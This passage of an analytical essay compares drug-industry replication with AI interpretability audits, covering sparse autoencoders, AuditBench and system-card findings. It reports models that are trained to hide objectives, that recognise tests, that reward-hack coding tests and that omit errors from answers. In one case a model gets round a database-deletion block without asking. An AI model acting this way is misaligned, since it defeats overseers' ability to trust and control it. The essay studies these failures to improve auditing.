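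One advantage of a money-back guarantee is that its price would indicate how confident a university was in its research. Suppose a university wants to earn $1 million on average from a finding, and must refund the whole payment if the finding fails. If it thinks the finding has an 80% chance of holding up, it needs to charge $1.25 million. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it needs to charge $2 million. If it refused to offer a guarantee at any reasonable price, the company could infer that it had little confidence in the finding.

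But someone would have to decide whether a finding had failed, and the company would gain from saying it had. Under Amgen's standard, that a result must be robust enough to drive a drug programme, a university would owe a refund even for effects that were real but narrow. Landreth's dispute with Amgen about powdered and dissolved bexarotene would have been even more bitter with a refund at stake. An independent laboratory could repeat the experiment under a protocol both sides had accepted, but the cancer project needed nearly four years per paper to do something similar.

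A refund guarantee might also make universities too cautious. Early research is supposed to be uncertain, and a university that feared refunds could offer companies only its safest work or insist on more secrecy. The university would normally have spent the money on salaries and equipment by the time a finding failed, so poorer universities would find the risk hardest to bear. The proposal also applies only to findings that a company pays a university to develop. Most companies find their ideas by reading papers, so they would have no contract under which to claim a refund.

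### Why companies keep their checks to themselves

Freedman and his colleagues reported that a company typically spends $500,000 to $2 million and three months to two years replicating an academic study before building on it. The company recovers that money by making better decisions. A competitor that reads the result can make the same decisions without paying for the replication.

Publishing would therefore either attract competitors to a good target or save them from a bad one. This is a free-rider problem, because everyone would benefit from shared results but each company would prefer that another paid for them.

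A rule that forced companies to publish every check could backfire, because some would wait for others to check first. Suppose five companies are interested in the same finding. Knowing whether it is true is worth $3 million to each, and a check costs $1 million. If results stay private, all five will pay for a check, since each gains $2 million. That wastes $4 million on repeated work, but every company learns the answer.

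Now suppose that every result must be published, and that the companies decide at the same time without consulting each other. Let q be the chance that any one of them doesn't check. A company that checks gains $2 million for certain. A company that waits gains $3 million if at least one of the other four checks, so neither choice is better when

2 = 3 × (1 − q⁴)

This makes q about 0.76, and the chance that none of the five checks is q⁵, or about 25%. The exact figure means little, because real companies can wait and see, talk to each other or sign contracts. But secrecy, despite its drawbacks, is part of what makes checking worthwhile for each company.

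Companies could avoid both problems by sharing the cost in advance. In this example, each would pay $200,000 and all of them would get the result. Six companies, including Regeneron, AstraZeneca and Pfizer, did something similar for genetic evidence in 2018, when they agreed to pay for sequencing the genes of 500,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study. They had the data to themselves for a limited time before other researchers could use it. Companies that used Amgen's publishing channel had to give away results they had already paid for, with no such head start.

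## How AI companies have tested whether their interpretability tools work

Drug companies have mostly kept their failed checks private, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a failed check of its own tools. Like much of the field, the team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that a much simpler method detected harmful requests better than autoencoders did, and that the team would give autoencoder research lower priority.

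Researchers have since run blind tests, in which investigators have to find a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also used interpretability to check new models before release. Those checks are harder to judge than DeepMind's experiment, because nobody knows in advance what there is to find.

### Probes and autoencoders

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. These numbers determine what the model writes next, but they mean nothing to a human reader.

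A linear probe is the simplest way to get information out of them. To detect harmful requests, for example, researchers collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless and record the model's activations for each. They then find the weights w and constant b that make the score

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

high for the harmful prompts and low for the others, where a₁ to aₙ are the activations. A probe is cheap to train and run, but it can only detect something that researchers already have labelled examples of.

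A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small neural network that learns a large dictionary of features, often more than 100,000, and rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then look at the text that makes a feature active and try to work out what it represents, such as a question mark or a mention of violence. Training adjusts the network to minimize

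loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where a is the original list of activations, â is the version rebuilt from the features, and λ is the price of using one more feature. If λ is 0.1, an extra feature is worth using only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1. Without the second term, the network could use thousands of features at once, and the result would be as hard to read as the original.

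This loss does not measure whether the features are meaningful or useful. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of a language model's "true" features to compare them with. The loss also gives the same penalty to a pair of features each active on 10% of tokens as to a pair active on 19% and 1%, although features that are active very often tend to be hard to interpret. The team found that an extra penalty on frequent features removed most such features with little reduction in accuracy.

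Researchers often grade an autoencoder by asking another language model to explain each feature, testing how well the explanation predicts when the feature is active, and averaging the scores. The average can be misleading. For example, an autoencoder might have 131,000 features, of which 128,000 each detect one particular pair of words and the other 3,000 rebuild nearly all of the activations. Almost 98% of its features would be easy to explain, but researchers would learn very little from those explanations about what the model was computing. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

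### DeepMind's negative result

The team couldn't check the features directly, so it tested whether they were useful. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were eventually going to help with something as ambitious as detecting deception, they should already make some smaller task easier. The task had to be one that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and the autoencoder had to be tested against simpler, properly implemented methods.

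They chose to detect harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, including requests disguised by a jailbreak, which is text that someone adds to get around a model's safety training. They also made some harmless prompts look dangerous, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful request. They kept some disguises out of the training data to see how well each method coped with unfamiliar ones:

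| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Four, mostly role-play | Two others |
| Harmless instructions about harmful text | Count the words, or ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals, or list synonyms |
| Prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850, mostly from different sources |

The team expected the autoencoder to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any pattern in thousands of numbers, including an accidental one such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless examples. A classifier that used only a few meaningful features should have been less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

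The linear probe was almost perfect. The chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder did worse. A classifier that used the autoencoder's single best feature couldn't fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features handled familiar kinds of prompt well but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

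The autoencoder also seems to discard information that the task needs. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, the probe's performance fell by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. If the team had tested only familiar prompts, it would have found almost no loss.

Most of the probe's alarms could be false despite its score of 0.999. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a company sets the probe to catch 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, only about 9% of the flagged prompts will be harmful. A probe that takes little compute could still be useful as a first filter before a slower check.

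One task on one model isn't much evidence against a whole method, and the team wrote that it wouldn't have changed direction because of this result alone. But other researchers had reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of simpler methods didn't consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues also cite disappointing results from using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models, steer their behaviour and detect deception.

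*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also describes problems in the earlier literature that resemble those in preclinical cancer research. The promising results each came from a detailed study of a single example, the comparisons with simpler methods varied in rigour, and there were surprisingly few published failures. DeepMind published its negative result in a collection of informal notes that the team hadn't thought suitable for a paper.

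DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders for the time being. The team turned to other approaches, such as comparing a model before and after a change in its training, and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It suspected that the field had put too much effort into autoencoders, though it didn't think they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them.

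### Is usefulness the right test?

The team's argument for judging methods by what they can do is persuasive because a method can easily do well on the alternatives without teaching researchers anything. A low loss shows that the autoencoder compresses activations well, and a high average interpretability score may only show that most of its features are trivial. A comparison with a linear probe, however, can show that the autoencoder performs worse.

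A practical test can also be unfair. Smith and colleagues admit that they were looking for a problem to suit a method they already had, so either result might have reflected their choice of task. In hindsight, they became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a probe at this task. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts that depends on the values of whoever labelled the prompts, in which case no small set of features would capture it. The experiment can't show whether the autoencoder lost for that reason or because it failed to learn the right features, in which case a better one would succeed.

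Autoencoders also helped the team clean up the data for the comparison in which autoencoders did poorly. The team noticed that one of the best autoencoder features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks, and found that only the harmless examples included questions. It removed this and other accidental differences. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned to use them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. Finding such flaws is a real advantage of autoencoders, but perhaps not a unique one, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets.

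The most convincing defence of autoencoders is that they can reveal things nobody was looking for. DeepMind could train a probe for harmful requests because it had thousands of examples of them. A company checking a new model for a hidden goal has no examples of the goal and may not have guessed what it is. So a method could do worse than a probe at detecting harmful prompts and still be worth using in an audit. A company can test this by giving auditors a model with a secret and seeing which tools help them discover it.

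### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The organizers know the answer, so they can score the auditors.

The best-known auditing game is from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to have an objective involving reward hacking (getting high scores in training in ways the developers didn't intend) and to conceal that objective. Three of four auditing teams found the objective.

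This shows that people can find a hidden objective in at least one model, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. By the method used earlier for Amgen's papers, three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate from 30% to 95%. The organizers also couldn't rerun the game with people who had already heard the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, solved both problems in *AuditBench* (2026) by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

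The researchers varied the training because they didn't know which kind of model would best resemble a real one with a problem. Each behaviour has four versions, from two choices:

- How the model learned the behaviour: it trained either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it.
- How it learned not to confess: it trained either on examples of evasive answers alone, or on those plus confessions marked as bad answers. The second method made confessions rarer.

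The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model and write the target's instructions. In most runs it also had one extra tool. Some of these tools were black-box, meaning that they used only the model's text. One let the auditor write the first words of the model's answer, and another had the model continue a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. The white-box tools used activations, and were the ones that tested interpretability:

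- A sparse autoencoder.
- The logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model seems to be heading towards.
- An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- Two kinds of steering, which add a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model towards honesty or towards confessing.

After a fixed amount of work, the auditor submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

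### What worked in AuditBench

The main results for all 56 models were:

| Auditor's extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's side of the chat, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without help | 34.5–35.0% |
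| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They helped only when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditor, because otherwise the auditor often didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it.

Whether the white-box tools helped depended on how the model had been trained:

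| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive answers only | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Evasive answers only | Almost none |
| Documents | Confessions marked as bad | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Confessions marked as bad | 3.8 points worse |

Averaged over all four kinds of model, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Honesty steering caused much of the harm, because it made models confess to faults they didn't have and sent the auditor after false leads. The other white-box tools must have been about three points better than no tool on average. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best of them. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

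Autoencoders had one clear success. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the auditor noticed this in only 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools. With the autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But an activation oracle raised this to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. The model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the result may overstate how well autoencoders would do on a new model.

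On other models, the autoencoder produced a relevant clue, but the auditor didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that did nothing except return the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming-competition problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A human expert or a stronger AI auditor might have done better with the same clue. AuditBench therefore measures how useful a tool is to one particular auditor, and the tool may be more useful to a better one.

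The results probably overstate how well auditing works in other ways too. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour and the auditor is told to look for one, so the success rates don't measure how often it would wrongly report one in a normal model. The auditor also gets ten guesses per audit. A company that repeated an audit 16 times to be safer would have up to 160 guesses and no answer key to show which was right.

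Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves unusually clear traces in its activations. In a study they cite, by Minder and colleagues, an AI agent that compared activations from before and after such training was significantly better at inferring what the training had been about than an agent that could only ask questions. A company auditing its own model would normally have the earlier version too, but a problem that developed gradually over a long period of training might not leave such an obvious difference.

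The number of audits also makes the results look more precise than they are. The 896 audits per tool covered only 14 behaviours in a single base model, so a tool that happened to suit a few behaviours could gain several points. This probably doesn't explain the large lead of the best black-box tools, but the differences between the white-box tools and no tool are much smaller.

The results are more believable because Anthropic's researchers had no obvious reason to make interpretability look bad, and because they reported that the company's own tool, Petri, lowered the auditor's success rate. They released the models, the training data and the auditor, so other researchers can repeat the test with a different tool or a better auditor.

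### A newer tool that gives its readings in words

In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers published better news for interpretability. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a tool that replaces the autoencoder's list of features with ordinary text. It uses two copies of the language model under study:

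1. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't rebuild the activations accurately. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. The researchers also tried the tool on an automated auditing test with a deliberately misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers wouldn't want. Auditing agents with the tool did better than those with the alternatives, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

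This test is the best published evidence that an interpretability tool can help an audit, but it involved only one misaligned model. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped auditors with models trained one way and hindered them with models trained another way. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that a test built around a single kind of training could create false confidence. Anthropic's researchers also developed the tool and ran the test.

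The new tool doesn't solve the problem of the missing answer key either. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activations, and a partly false description could do that. For instance, the two copies might come to use a phrase in a way a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards accuracy. They checked their main examples with other methods, such as changing the prompt and seeing whether the model responded as the description implied.

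### Interpretability in release decisions

Anthropic used the new tool before it published the paper. With each model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. It released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 4.6 improves agentic performance and model safety* (2026) called the safety testing before that release Anthropic's most extensive so far. The testing included new interpretability methods meant to find problems that ordinary tests might miss.

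Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report cases in which the model's activations suggested that it recognized a test, although nothing in its text did. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. Someone who read only the model's answers and written reasoning in these cases would have had no reason to doubt the results.

Four months later, Anthropic used interpretability on a different question in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. The analyses indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them, so it wasn't simply failing to recognize that they were wrong.

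Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic's automated monitoring had flagged some transcripts of the model's work as concerning. An investigator based on Claude read them alongside descriptions of the model's activations, and looked for places where the two didn't match. Claude then sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed the results. The main groups included cases in which the activations suggested that the model was:

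- treating a task as a test with a hidden grader
- representing an action as destructive, or outside what the user had asked for, while taking it
- representing its own statements as invented
- representing a user's consent that the user had never given

In one case, the model was checking expenses and found that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. A careful reader could have caught that omission from the text alone, so the tool added only a possible reason for it.

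The tool was more useful in another case, in which a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a company's live database. The model's written reasoning considered a workaround and the option of leaving the decision to the user, and the model then used the workaround without asking. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model's activations represented the user as having approved the deletion. If so, the developers need to stop the model from treating actions as approved when they aren't. If the activations instead represented the deletion as unapproved, the developers need to stop the model from ignoring the rules, which may require different training. A wrong description could therefore lead them to fix the wrong problem.

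This kind of check has limits. The investigator looked at transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so it could help explain known problems but was less likely to find ones the monitoring had missed. Most of the transcripts also came from an early version of the model, and all the activations came from a version before the one Anthropic released. The card gives examples of several groups, but not how many transcripts fell into each or how often the descriptions were wrong. When one Claude model investigates another, they may also share blind spots.

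The system card presents this work as a check on the reliability of its other evidence. The main alignment results came from a behavioural audit of about 3,200 simulated investigations and from monitoring how Anthropic's own staff used the model. The card sets no standard that the interpretability results had to meet before the model's release, so it's hard to know what result would have delayed it.

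Interpretability has a similarly limited role in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which makes the company's overall case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One of the report's eight main claims is that severe, widespread, undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and the alignment assessment is one of four arguments for that claim. If the assessment used interpretability in the same way as the Opus 5 card, a serious mistake in the tools would weaken the overall case but not destroy it.

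In the August report Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents evidently affected the estimate more than any reassurance from the earlier audits.

### What outsiders could check

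The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 before release and could read all of its written reasoning. When the institute asked it to, the model could usually tell real use from the institute's test scenarios and from artificial copies of real use. In one comparison with such copies, it was right 95% of the time. The institute therefore couldn't be confident that good behaviour in its tests would continue after release, because a model might recognize a test and change its behaviour without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

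Interpretability tools are supposed to detect that. But in its account of its access, which Anthropic reproduces in the card, the institute mentions the model's reasoning but not its activations. If the institute had only the text, it couldn't have checked Anthropic's interpretability results or used the same tools to answer its own question.

Outside testing of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, instead examined whether the model could greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, had access for 10 business days through the interface that software developers use. It explicitly didn't assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties. METR wasn't paid. It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. These conditions are reasonable for a test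 of abilities, but the test provides no independent evidence about the model's goals. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the alignment risk at "low" and refers readers to the company's own August report.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model achieved the best results so far on the company's behavioural audit. This is encouraging only if the model behaves the same way outside the audit, and later results have made that assumption less safe. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also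 relied on several other kinds of evidence, including monitoring during training, outside tests and interpretability.

As models recognize tests more often, Anthropic has a greater need for interpretability tools that work, but it can rely less on behaviour in tests to confirm what the tools show. Outsiders can study its natural language autoencoders, because Anthropic released the code and trained versions for several open models. But they can't check whether the descriptions in the Opus 5 card were accurate, because that requires Opus 5's activations.

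### Repeating circuit tracing on open models

Outsiders have gone furthest in repeating Anthropic's work on circuit tracing. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a way to draw the steps a model takes to reach a particular output. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations, but a transcoder uses sparse features to imitate part of the computation the model performs between layers. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows which features were active for a prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the final answer. They developed the method on a small 18-layer model and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper.

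Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the Haiku experiments, because the company hasn't released that model's weights, the numbers that define it. But in May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library that let researchers draw the graphs for popular open models. People could explore the graphs without writing code on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

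In August researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published replications and extensions of the method. Lin (2025) announced the results in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, along with new software and trained transcoders. Neuronpedia's users could now also change a feature's strength and see how the model's output changed. This check is important because a graph only approximates what the model computes. If a graph shows that a feature caused an answer, but suppressing it makes no difference, the graph is probably wrong.

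Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the method on how a language model decides that one number is greater than another. Other researchers had already explained how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, does this, so Goodfire could compare its graphs with an independent account. It concluded that the method could find interesting structure in a model with little human guidance. But its results also contained hints that different tools of this kind may divide the same computation into different parts. That would be a problem for an auditor, who needs to know whether a feature is part of the model or a result of the tool.

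The collaboration wasn't an independent test in the way the cancer project was. Two lead researchers on Anthropic's original paper, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, were also among the main contributors to the replication. Working with the original researchers makes it easier to get a method running correctly, but it left the group less detached from the claims it was checking. On the other hand, the group included Neel Nanda and Callum McDougall of DeepMind, who had helped write the negative report on autoencoders five months earlier. That report predicted that transcoders were also unlikely to transform the field any time soon.

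In the terms used for cancer research, these studies are closer to testing a claim in another model than to direct replication. They are good evidence that other people can use circuit tracing and get sensible results, but they don't confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude 3.5 Haiku. A method that other laboratories can repeat may still be of little use in an audit. For example, many groups had trained sparse autoencoders successfully before DeepMind compared one with a linear probe.

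## How far the drug-company case carries over to AI companies

Amgen and Bayer were checking other people's claims. If a university's finding was false, the university still had its paper, but the company lost the money it had spent building on the finding. By contrast, an AI company that audits its own model sells the model if it passes, and often develops the auditing tool as well. If the audit misses a dangerous flaw, the company may lose customers or face lawsuits, but much of the harm could fall on other people.

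An AI company therefore has some of the incentives of a buyer testing a claim and some of those of a seller making one. Drug companies are buyers at some stages of a project and sellers at others, and researchers have studied the results they report in both roles.

### Company-funded animal studies of statins

In trials on people, company funding tends to go with larger benefits for the company's drug. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, checked whether the same was true of animal studies. They collected 63 published studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce atherosclerosis (the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries). They could combine the data from 49 of them, and the company-funded ones had found much smaller effects:

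| Funding | Studies | Average reduction in disease, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some or all from companies | 15 | 0.73 | 0.47–1.00 |
| None from companies | 23 | 1.99 | 1.31–2.68 |
| Not stated | 11 | 0.93 | 0.61–1.24 |

Krauth and colleagues suggest that companies gain from caution before clinical trials and from exaggeration during them. A company that overestimates a drug in mice will pay for trials that fail, but one that overestimates it in phase 3 may get it approved. This explanation fits what Amgen and Bayer did, but it fits the statin studies less well. Those studies appeared between 1991 and 2012, when companies were already selling several of the drugs, so many of them probably had nothing to do with a decision to start trials.

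Anglemyer, Krauth and Bero (2015), in *Industry sponsorship and publication bias among animal studies*, offer another explanation, that academics may prefer to publish only striking results. They used a statistical method that looks for a shortage of small studies with weak results and estimates what the missing ones would have shown. This correction reduced the estimated effect from 1.99 to 1.25 in studies without company funding and from 0.73 to 0.58 in company-funded studies, so about half of the gap disappeared. In a second set, of 45 studies on statins and bone, the company-funded studies again found a smaller effect (0.13 against 0.48), but there were only six of them and the difference could easily be chance.

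The statin studies are only weak evidence that a commercial stake makes researchers stricter. Just three of the original 63 were funded by companies alone, and companies may have kept other studies private. Krauth and colleagues cite a survey of Dutch animal laboratories which suggests that selective publication is more common in company-funded work.

The papers' written conclusions also seemed to differ from their numerical results. Of the 19 papers with company funding, 18 reached a conclusion that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 without company funding. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that readers of company research should pay more attention to the measurements than to the summary.

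### What antidepressant makers filed and what they published

By phase 3, a drug company is trying to sell something. American rules make it possible to see what this does to the published results, because companies have to show the FDA even the trials that they never publish. The system works like this:

1. The company registers every trial it intends to use in an application for approval.
2. The trial's protocol sets out in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data.
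3. The company reports the results using those methods and hands over the raw data.
4. FDA statisticians run their own analyses to check the results.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which had involved 12,564 patients. They then looked for the same trials in journals:

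| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

According to the FDA, 51% of the trials had succeeded, but a doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% had. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. Of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, nine left out the main result and two presented a more favorable result ahead of it.

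Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had held papers back or the journals had rejected them. The problem also varies between types of drug. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* made the same comparison for 24 trials. Four were unpublished, and the average effect was only slightly larger in the journals than in the FDA's reviews.

FDA review stopped companies from hiding failed trials from the regulator, but not from doctors. Hiding them from doctors became harder after new requirements to register clinical trials came in in 2005 and a 2007 law required companies to report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from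 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the average effect size had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05.

The new rules may not explain all of the improvement, because the newer trials were also about three times as large, and a large trial is harder to leave unpublished. The improvement was uneven. Eight of the 15 negative trials still weren't reported accurately, and five of those eight were unpublished trials of one drug, vilazodone.

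Someone who reads an AI company's system card today is in much the same position as a doctor reading journals before 2005. AI companies have published some unflattering results, including DeepMind's results on autoencoders. But outsiders have no complete list of the audits a company has run, so they can't count the missing bad results the way Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants.

### Comparing the two industries

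An AI company's release audit shares some features with each of the drug companies' two roles:

| | Drug company checking a target | Drug company seeking approval | AI company auditing its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim? | A university team | The company | The company, often with its own tools |
| Who pays if it is false? | The company | Patients and insurers, then the company | Users and bystanders, then the company |
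| When does the truth arrive? | Usually by phase 2, about seven and a half years into a cancer project | In phase 3, although rare harms can take longer | After an incident, if ever |
| Who sees the failures? | Usually only the company | The FDA, and increasingly the public | The company and any evaluators it lets in |
| Can outsiders obtain the materials? | Often, but slowly | The FDA gets the raw data | Easily for open models, rarely for the company's best ones |

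The timing of an audit matters, as does who pays for it. Amgen checked a target before spending much on it, so a bad result saved the company money. An AI company's release audit is more like a phase 3 trial than like target validation, because the company has already paid to train the model and a bad result delays a product that is otherwise ready to sell.

Interpretability is closer to target validation when engineers use it during training. If a tool gives them the wrong explanation for why a model cheats on programming tasks, they will waste time on the wrong fix, and they'll notice when the cheating continues. The company itself suffers from the mistake and soon discovers it, as Amgen would have. If the drug companies' experience is a guide, interpretability tools should become reliable for this kind of work sooner than for finding hidden goals.

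AI companies can share their research material more easily than biologists can. The cancer project waited more than a year for one plasmid, and cells can change as they divide, but a copy of a model's weights is exact. A company that wanted outsiders to repeat an audit could give them the same model immediately. Companies hold back because of commercial secrecy and the risk of theft, which may be good reasons, and not because of any technical obstacle.

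### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 10% of new models have a hidden flaw, and that an audit raises a false alarm for 10% of the models that don't. The risk that remains after a clean audit is

f(1 − c) / (f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − a))

where f is the share of models with a flaw, c is the share of flaws that the audit catches, and a is the false-alarm rate. The results for 1,000 models are:

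| | Audit catches 75% of flaws | Audit catches 25% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models that pass | 25 | 75 |
| Sound models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Risk after a clean audit | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Flawed models that raise an alarm | 75 | 25 |
| Sound models that raise an alarm | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 45% | 22% |

The better audit reduces the risk by more than two-thirds and the worse one barely changes it, but both would appear in a system card as an audit that found nothing.

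The 75% comes from the auditing game, in which three of four teams found an objective that researchers had planted. Nobody knows how often the same methods would find a flaw that developed by accident during ordinary training. The rate could be 25% or lower, especially if planted flaws leave clearer traces. It could also be higher, since auditors have better tools now.

False alarms are also a problem, since they make up more than half of all alarms even with the better audit. A company with a launch date will be tempted to dismiss an alarm, and it will often be right to do so.

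In drug development, a phase 3 trial would show which column was correct. Hundreds of patients receive either the new drug or the alternative, the company has to say in advance what would count as success, and it gets the result before the drug goes on general sale. AI companies release models without a comparison group, and a flaw might appear only in unusual circumstances. Running more tests would not be enough, because recent models can often detect that they are being tested.

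If ten models pass a company's audits and none turns out to be flawed after release, that is only weak evidence that the audits are good. Even if every flaw in a released model eventually came to light, the chance of such a record would be 74% with the better audit and 41% with the worse one. The company would need to follow about 100 cleared models to have an 80% chance of telling the two audits apart.

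### Does the need for useful tools keep researchers honest?

Some interpretability researchers think that testing methods on practical tasks is the best way to keep their field rigorous. DeepMind's team is the clearest example. It gave autoencoders a lower priority after a simpler method beat them at detecting harmful requests. A company that needs to detect those requests will use whatever works, even if another method is more interesting, much as Amgen would drop a target that failed its checks, however famous the paper behind it.

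Critics such as Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, ask interpretability researchers to show that their tools have engineering value. To do that, researchers would have to show that the tools helped someone find or fix a problem, and did so better than methods that need fewer resources. By that standard, a company's announcement that it used interpretability before a release isn't evidence that the tools work.

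The two sides mostly agree about what a good test looks like. It is harder to say whether a company's needs will lead it to run such tests. That probably depends on whether the company finds out when a tool is wrong. DeepMind's labelled prompts showed that the autoencoder performed worse than the alternative, but nobody has labels for a hidden goal in a new model. A tool that never found one would be cheap and convenient, and the company might keep using it for years.

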